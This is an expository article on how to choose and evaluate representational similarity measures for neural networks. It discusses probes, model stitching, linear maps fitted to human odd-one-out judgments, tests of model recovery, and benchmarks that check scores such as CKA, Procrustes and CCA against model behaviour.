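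How a measure penalizes probe complexity also determines its invariances, and not always as researchers intend. The variational code that Voita and Titov used saves bits by removing whole units, including those of the layer being probed. A rotation can spread information over more of that layer's units and lengthen the code. They report results that are stable across probe designs and random seeds, which doesn't imply stability under a change of coordinates.

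### Information the network does not use

All these methods measure what someone could read from a layer, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose a layer has one unit for size and one for danger, but the next layer gives the danger unit a weight of zero. A probe on the first layer can predict danger perfectly, yet deleting the danger unit would not change any output.

A probe's score depends on the best map in its class, whereas the network applies one particular set of weights to the layer's activations. A measure of what the network uses should stay the same when a reparameterization changes the activations and those weights together without changing the network's function, but it should be able to change when only the activations change.

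Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested whether common similarity scores reflect the information a network uses. They disabled groups of units and measured the changes in the network's performance and in the accuracy of linear decoding from the layer. Every score they tested tracked the change in decoding accuracy more closely than the change in performance. On average, Procrustes and CKA tracked both changes better than versions of CCA with a penalty, but their advantage was smaller for performance.

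Disabling units is a more direct test than decoding of whether a network uses the information they carry, but it can underestimate that use. If two groups of units carry the same information, disabling either one alone may not reduce performance, even though the network normally relies on both.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed networks' internal organisation more selectively. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an additional objective that made units form functional clusters. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, but the two kinds of network differed in which features contributed to their decisions and in how their units were connected. Scores that ignore rotations could be expected to miss some of this, since a rotation can create or destroy clusters of similar units. Bertram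 and colleagues say these scores were not designed to show that two networks have the same mechanism.

Model stitching feeds one network's activations through a fitted map into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. This appears to avoid the problem, because the reader is part of a real network. According to Almudévar and Ortega, however, success in one direction is not enough to show that the representations agree, since the activations can contain everything the other network needs and much more. They found that stitching often worked better in one direction than in the other.

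Success in both directions would still be evidence only about performance on the task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched together networks that did entirely different tasks on different kinds of data, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. The noise contains no information about what a photograph shows, but if each cluster corresponds to a class, the fitted map only has to send the cluster to a region that the second network assigns to that class.

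### Maps fitted to human choices

Researchers also fit maps to human similarity judgments. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), the starting point is the odd-one-out choice that a vision model's own similarities predict, which the paper calls zero-shot accuracy. It then fits a matrix $W$ to the human choices in THINGS, replacing the table of similarities with

$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}.$$

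The fit maximises the probability of people's choices, with a penalty on large entries in $W$, and the test uses images left out of the fit. A variant in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds a constant vector, which lets the fit compensate for shifts too.

Without the penalty, the fitted score is as permissive as CCA on the model's side. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, the fit can use $A^{-1}W$ and get the same table. In the four-animal example, a $W$ that multiplies danger by 10 fully restores the shrunken axis, but no $W$ can restore an axis that has been deleted.

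Fitting raises agreement considerably. Avitan and Golan compared 20 vision models on THINGS under four levels of flexibility. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and disagreement between people caps accuracy at about 68%. The averages and gaps below come from their figures for each model:

| Map from activations to choices | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
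| A separate scale for each unit | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Linear, to 30 dimensions | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Linear, to as many dimensions as units | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

The linear maps added about 12 points on average and roughly halved the differences between models. They also changed the ranking. SimCLR, a self-supervised model, rose from seventeenth place to fifth.

Fitting a more flexible map can make a measure less invariant. Zero-shot similarities are dot products, so rotating the activations doesn't change them. Fitting a separate scale for each unit loses this invariance because these scalings can't rotate the activations. Where a network's architecture makes rotations arbitrary, the fitted score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, even though it predicts human judgments better than the zero-shot score does.

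Fitting a map to increase agreement with people can also make a representation less useful for new tasks, as Muttenthaler and colleagues found in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). A map that only has to predict choices among everyday objects need not preserve finer distinctions, such as those between similar breeds of dog. The researchers therefore added a second objective that keeps each image's original neighbours close. They reported that the resulting representations agreed better with people and also performed better on several vision tasks.

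A gain in agreement from fitting is a real gain if the aim is to improve a model, but it is harder to interpret if the aim is to find out which model already organises objects as people do.

### Recovering a known model

An unpenalised linear fit can remove the difference between two networks that make different choices. In one toy network the danger axis is shrunk tenfold, and in another the size axis is. Given mouse, wasp and cow, the first pairs the mouse with the wasp and the second pairs it with the cow, so a few choices would tell them apart. After the fit, both can reproduce the human square exactly. If a simulated person's choices were then based on one of the fitted networks, the other would predict them equally well, and no amount of data would identify which network they came from.

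Real models are not exact linear transformations of one another, so Avitan and Golan measured how often this kind of confusion occurs. They fitted each of the 20 models to about 4.5 million human choices, then adjusted the randomness of each model's choices until its simulated answers varied as much as real people's.

In each simulation, one fitted model generated choices for new triplets in place of the human participants. A separate full linear map was then fitted to these choices for each of the 20 models, including the one that had generated them, starting from the model's original activations. The penalty was tuned on separate images, and each model predicted choices about images not used to fit its map. The simulation counted as a success if the model that had generated the data had the highest accuracy. Each model generated data 30 times at each of 18 dataset sizes, for a total of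 600 simulations per size.

Picking a model at random would find the true one 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets, the true model ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of small-scale experiments, it ranked first less than half the time. With 4.2 million, the rate was still below 80% and had levelled off.

The errors were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, a model trained to match images with captions, repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second, on average, on their own data. Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70%. Avitan and Golan also found that the top-ranked model had the same kind of training (supervised, self-supervised or matching images with text) as the model that generated the data in only 73.7% of simulations.

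Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions, which suggests that the number of adjustable weights was not the main problem. That number was a plausible cause because it is larger for models with more units, and several models had more units than there were training images. An unpenalised map could therefore have fitted almost any table of similarities on those images.

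Two other factors did predict failure. The first was how far the fit to human choices had shifted a model's distances, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after the fit. This shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.54 for DINOv2. The true model's advantage over its rivals was smaller when its shift was larger, probably because the penalty favours small changes, which puts a model that must change a lot to reproduce its own simulated choices at a disadvantage against one that started closer to people. The second factor was the number of dimensions the true model effectively used after the fit, with models that used more being harder to recover.

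### Predicting people or telling models apart

When Avitan and Golan restricted the maps, recovery improved and predictions of human choices got worse. Both effects occur because a flexible map removes differences between a model and people. Removing them improves prediction, but many of them also distinguish one model from another.

Fitted scores are still informative despite this result. A success rate approaching 80% among 20 candidates is far above chance, and the test was demanding because fitting to human data had already made the generating models more similar. The test also scored each model only on whether its top choice was right. Comparing the probabilities that models gave to each answer would use more of the data and might distinguish the models better.

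The test was too easy in another respect, since the true model was always among the candidates. In a real comparison with people, none of the candidates is the true model, so the winner is at best the closest of several wrong ones. The simulations also cover only odd-one-out choices. The same concern exists in neuroscience, where Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, report that very different networks match brain data about equally well, especially when the map from model to brain is flexible. But Avitan and Golan caution that their percentages can't be applied to brain recordings.

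The fitted map is still worth keeping, because even a network that processed images much as people do would probably weight some features differently, and people differ from one another as well. A zero-shot score penalizes the model for all such differences. But a lead of one or two points after fitting, like those among the top models on THINGS, is weak evidence that the leading model's own representation is more human-like.

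Avitan and Golan suggest selecting triplets on which the fitted models disagree, since random triplets include many on which all the models agree, and these can't help to choose between them. Another suggestion is to constrain the map using what is known about differences between individuals, so that a model gets roughly as much freedom as it takes to turn one person's similarities into another's. This would give the choice of maps an empirical basis, but it requires many judgments from each person, and the THINGS participants averaged only about 380 choices each.

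## Testing scores against what models do

Researchers can also choose invariances by looking at behaviour. On this proposal, a score should ignore any change to a representation that doesn't affect what the network does.

### The argument from use

Researchers compare representations mainly to learn what networks compute, so a difference between two representations matters only if it affects behaviour, such as the labels a network gives to photographs. A score should therefore change if and only if behaviour changes. In the terms of measurement theory, the admissible transformations of a representation are those that don't change behaviour.

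Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, defend only half of this conclusion. They don't want networks that behave very differently to get a high similarity score, but they accept that networks with similar behaviour may get a low one, because large networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. This version is easier to defend, but it doesn't help researchers decide which differences a score should ignore, since a score that gave 0 to every pair of non-identical networks would satisfy it.

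Tests based on the argument assume its stronger version. Researchers collect some networks, measure how differently each pair behaves, and correlate those differences with the similarity score. It then counts against the score if it is low for two networks that behave alike or high for two that behave differently.

### Random seeds and deleted directions

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced this way of testing scores. They wanted a score to react to changes that alter function (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). They compared linear CKA, PWCCA (the version of CCA that gives more weight to larger directions) and Procrustes distance (the gap that remains after the best rotation).

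A test of specificity compared the layers of five pairs of BERT language models trained from different random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of its partner than from any other layer in its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes, this was true only when the other layer in the same model was at least four or five layers away from layer 7.

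Researchers tested sensitivity by deleting directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which its representations varied least. They recorded when each score first changed by more than a new random seed would cause, and how far the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen by then. The probe started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Directions deleted before it registered a change | Probe accuracy by then |
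|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did badly because it squares the length of each direction. Suppose a layer has three uncorrelated directions with lengths 10, 3 and 1, and a researcher deletes the two shorter ones. Linear CKA between the original layer and what remains is

$$\frac{10^2}{\sqrt{10^4 + 3^4 + 1^4}} \approx 0.996.$$

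The Procrustes equivalent uses the lengths themselves and gives $10/\sqrt{10^2+3^2+1^2} \approx 0.953$. CCA, averaged over the three original directions, drops to 0.33. Removing the two shorter directions would hardly lower CKA, even if a probe relied on them.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. In each collection of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference and asked whether representations further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. They chose the most accurate one because two inaccurate models may make different mistakes and so be very unlike each other. These are some of the rank correlations:

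| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted directions, BERT | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on HANS, a set of misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
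| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed, image classifiers | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Too few inputs |

Procrustes rarely came first, but it was never far behind the best score, so Ding and colleagues recommend it. Its average across the language tests was only slightly higher than the others, at 0.58 compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. In the last three rows, none of the scores was very useful.

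The HANS result undermines the original test of specificity. The 100 models in that row differed only in their fine-tuning seed and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores partly tracked this difference, even though the researchers calculated them from ordinary sentences. So changing the seed can change how a model behaves, and a score that never varied with the seed would miss this.

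### Twenty-four scores and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 scores, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as scientific papers linked by citations). Two of its six tests follow the argument from use and check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a score can detect differences deliberately created in training. The researchers trained groups of networks that differed in the share of random labels, the shortcuts in the data or the amount of distortion in the training inputs, and networks should score as more similar within a group than between groups. The last test, which is similar to layer matching, checks whether layers score as less similar the further apart they are.

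No score was best on every test. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how much an input's nearest neighbours overlap between two representations, ranked first for vision, and scores based on neighbours also did well for graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT and of one graph network perfectly (a correlation of 1.00), but its correlation on an image classifier was only 0.11.

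Most of these scores differ in several ways at once, so their rankings provide little evidence about any single invariance. The exception is a pair of Procrustes distances that differ only in whether they first normalise the overall size of each representation. Only the one that does is invariant to isotropic scaling.

| Test | Ignores overall scale | Reacts to overall scale |
|---|---|---|
| Separating BERT models by their share of random labels (1 is perfect) | 0.49 | 0.86 |
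| Correlation with differences in a graph network's predictions | 0.63 | −0.18 |

Overall scale was informative in the first case and harmful in the second. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that when normalising consistently makes results worse, the size of the activations may carry meaning. Comparing results with and without normalising is therefore a useful way to look for excess invariance, although the answer may apply only to the kind of network and the difference tested.

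Small differences between these results shouldn't carry much weight. As *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains, each correlation with behaviour comes from the 45 possible pairs of ten networks. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the standard error would be about 0.15.

### Behaviour or ancestry

Bo and colleagues tested eight common scores on 20 sets of images and 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures. They trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations, then compared the classifiers' confidence, the classes they confused and the images they got right. Wu and colleagues measured how well each score separates families of their 35 vision models with different architectures or training methods, relative to the spread of the scores.

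| Score | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of model families (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.02 (SVCCA) and 1.55 (PWCCA) |

Both studies rank the most permissive scores last, but they differ on which scores rank highest. The two criteria can also conflict. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, every measure of behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained models, by at least 1.68 on the same kind of scale, but none separated architectures by more than 0.61. The soft matching distance, which pairs up single units, separated architectures best (1.61). Wu and colleagues would count that in its favour, but it matters little on the argument from use, because the architectures hardly differed in behaviour.

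Including untrained models makes the correlations with behaviour harder to interpret. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models by 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. A score that only detected whether a network had been trained might therefore also have correlated well with behaviour. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied coarse distinctions and did not fully explore finer ones.

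CCA's last place is also surprising because a linear classifier trained without a penalty can undo any invertible linear transformation of the activations, so the behaviour in this experiment should have had almost the same invariance as CCA. But a score with the right invariances can still give too much weight to differences that don't affect behaviour. For example, the two toy networks that shared a large direction but not a small one had a linear CKA of 0.9999 and a CCA of 0.5, although classifiers for the concept they share would behave identically on both. If training tends to enlarge the directions that a task needs, CKA and Procrustes will track behaviour better than CCA even when behaviour doesn't depend on scale. A score's correlation with behaviour is therefore evidence about its whole formula, and only indirect evidence about its invariances.

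Since each score picks up something different, Wu and colleagues also combined seven of them. Their method turns each score into a web of links between models, then repeatedly strengthens links that several scores support. The combined score separated families by 12.42, about three times as well as the best single score. It also grouped all the self-supervised models together, whatever their architecture. But its value for two models depends on which other models are in the collection, so adding another model can change how similar those two appear. That may be fine for sorting models into families, but it is a drawback for reporting how well one network agrees with people.

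### The tasks a score assumes

These benchmarks at least state which behaviour they use. Similarity scores assume tasks of their own, usually without anyone mentioning them. When Harvey and colleagues interpret linear CKA and a version of CCA as average agreement between linear readouts, both scores assume the same targets. Before normalisation, the average agreement is

$$\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Z K_Y),$$

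where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For linear CKA, $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the tables of inner products between inputs, apart from a constant factor. $K_Z$ is a similar table for the targets, and shows which inputs tend to receive similar values.

CKA and CCA both set $K_Z$ to the identity matrix, so the targets have the same variance on every input and are uncorrelated between inputs. Two photographs of the same cat are then no more likely to share a label than a photograph of a cat and one of a ship.

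The four animals show how much this assumption can matter. Suppose one network represents size and danger, and another represents size and the third pattern (1 for mouse and tiger, −1 for wasp and cow), with all directions equally large. If the shares of tasks about size, danger and the third pattern are $p$, $q$ and $r$, the normalised agreement is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{(p+q)(p+r)}}.$$

| Tasks about size | Tasks about danger | Tasks about the third pattern | Agreement |
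|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 0.50 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.18 |

Linear CKA gives 0.50, the value for equal shares. The two networks agree completely about size and not at all about danger, so any value in between depends on the choice of tasks. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which two representations agree most and least, which can reveal differences that are lost in an average.

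If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their readouts must also be small, although Procrustes distance isn't itself an average of this kind. The average difference can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, if the representations differ slightly in many directions. For example, at a Procrustes distance of 1, where the maximum is about 1.41, the typical difference between readouts is at least 0.71 if the representations differ in about two directions, but can be as low as 0.14 if they differ in about fifty. Procrustes is therefore the stricter score, which fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that it registered deleted directions sooner than CKA did.

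### Behaviour that nobody tested

Ding and colleagues argue that scores calculated from representations are useful even if only behaviour matters, because any set of behavioural tests is limited and a score may reveal differences the tests miss. The HANS result supports them, since the scores partly predicted accuracy on a kind of sentence that wasn't used to calculate any of them. But the results for antonyms, numbers and corrupted images show that researchers can't rely on scores to do this.

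Some differences between networks can't be detected from the tested inputs. Braun and colleagues describe linear networks whose training inputs never vary in certain directions. The weights for those directions can take any value without affecting the hidden activations or the outputs on the training inputs. Two such networks would match on every tested input, so no score could distinguish them, but they would give different answers to a new input. No choice of invariances can solve this problem, because the activation matrix doesn't contain the necessary information.

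Conversely, representations can differ enormously while the tested behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still gave every training image the same label as before. They also proved that, in linear networks, achieving the lowest possible error on a second dataset doesn't force the hidden activations to reflect the task. Requiring models to agree on more test inputs therefore won't necessarily make their representations more alike.

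The argument from use implies that a score should ignore the elephants. That is reasonable for a claim about which digit the network reports, but too permissive for a claim about how it reaches its answer. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in robustness. Someone could count robustness as behaviour, but the tests would then have to include damaged weights as well as new inputs. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has the same difficulty, since two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside.

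### Which behaviour

How well a score matches models' behaviour depends on how researchers measure that behaviour, even when the networks and inputs stay the same. Klabunde and colleagues ran both of their prediction-based tests on the same ten BERT models, which were trained to classify film reviews. One test compares the models' overall accuracy, and the other compares the probabilities they give for each review.

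| Score | Correlation with differences in accuracy | Correlation with differences in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 |

The first four scores track predictions fairly well but are nearly useless, or worse, for accuracy. This makes sense, because accuracy treats two models as the same if each gets 90% of reviews right, even when they make mistakes on different reviews. Accuracy is therefore a poor standard for judging whether their representations differ.

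Almudévar and Ortega show more systematically that the level of detail matters. They took networks trained on 100 image classes, which fall into 20 broader groups, and measured how well one network's activations could replace another's once transformed by a fitted map. Agreement was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes. In theory, this must happen when the replacement works perfectly for the classes, because the class determines the group. The reverse doesn't hold, since two networks may agree that a photograph shows a flower but not on which flower.

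The broader the task, the fewer changes it allows. If the task is only to say whether an animal is large, deleting the danger axis makes no difference, so a score should ignore the deletion. If the network must also say whether the animal is dangerous, the deletion matters, but shrinking the axis tenfold may not, because a new readout can compensate. If the task is to predict which animal people would pick as the odd one out, using the distances in the representation as they stand, the shrinkage matters too. Almudévar and Ortega place reconstructing the whole input at the far end of this range, because it requires the network to keep all the information in the input.

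The argument from use therefore gives a different set of invariances for each behaviour, and researchers still have to choose the behaviour. This is progress, because a choice between "large or small" and "odd one out" is easier to discuss than a choice between two groups of matrices. But the score that wins a benchmark based on classification may not be the best one for comparing a network with people, and none of the tests above used human similarity judgments.

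### Stable readings of the wrong thing

A score can predict behaviour well without measuring the concept it is meant to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) makes a similar point about models used as measuring instruments. Ordinary evaluation tests whether a model's predictions are accurate, but not whether another model, equally acceptable by the same standards, would give the same readings. Žliobaitė calls this second property measurement stability, which requires the readings of all such models to agree, apart from admissible transformations of the scale.

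Suppose two learned thermometers take readings at true temperatures of 5, 15 and 25 °C:

| True temperature | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 25 | 26 | 24 |

A and B are both wrong by exactly one degree every time, so their average error is the same. But the second rise is larger than the first in A (12 degrees against 8) and smaller in B. Comparing the sizes of two differences is meaningful on an interval scale, and converting to Fahrenheit would not remove the contradiction.

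Žliobaitė found a real case with air-quality sensors. Two linear models estimated temperature from partly different sensors. Both learned from an earlier period and made predictions for a later one. They had similar errors, similarly reliable confidence intervals and a similar response to added noise, yet the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the true temperature. The case shows that the usual checks can miss the problem, but not how often ordinary retraining causes it, because there was only one pair of models and Žliobaitė chose their sensors to differ.

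The same check applies to claims about concepts in neural networks. If a researcher finds a direction for danger in one network, an equally accurate network trained from another seed should order animals along its own danger direction in much the same way. The raw activations can differ, because only the readings along the direction need to be stable. If the two orders differ systematically, the direction may still be useful for prediction, but it isn't yet a measurement of danger. A ranking of networks by their agreement with people needs a similar check, since retraining the networks might change which one comes first.

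Žliobaitė points out that stability isn't enough either, because models can agree with one another and all be inaccurate. Suppose a researcher retrains a network ten times and each version ranks the animals by danger in the same order. All ten might still be ranking them by size, if the larger animals in the training photographs were always the more dangerous ones.
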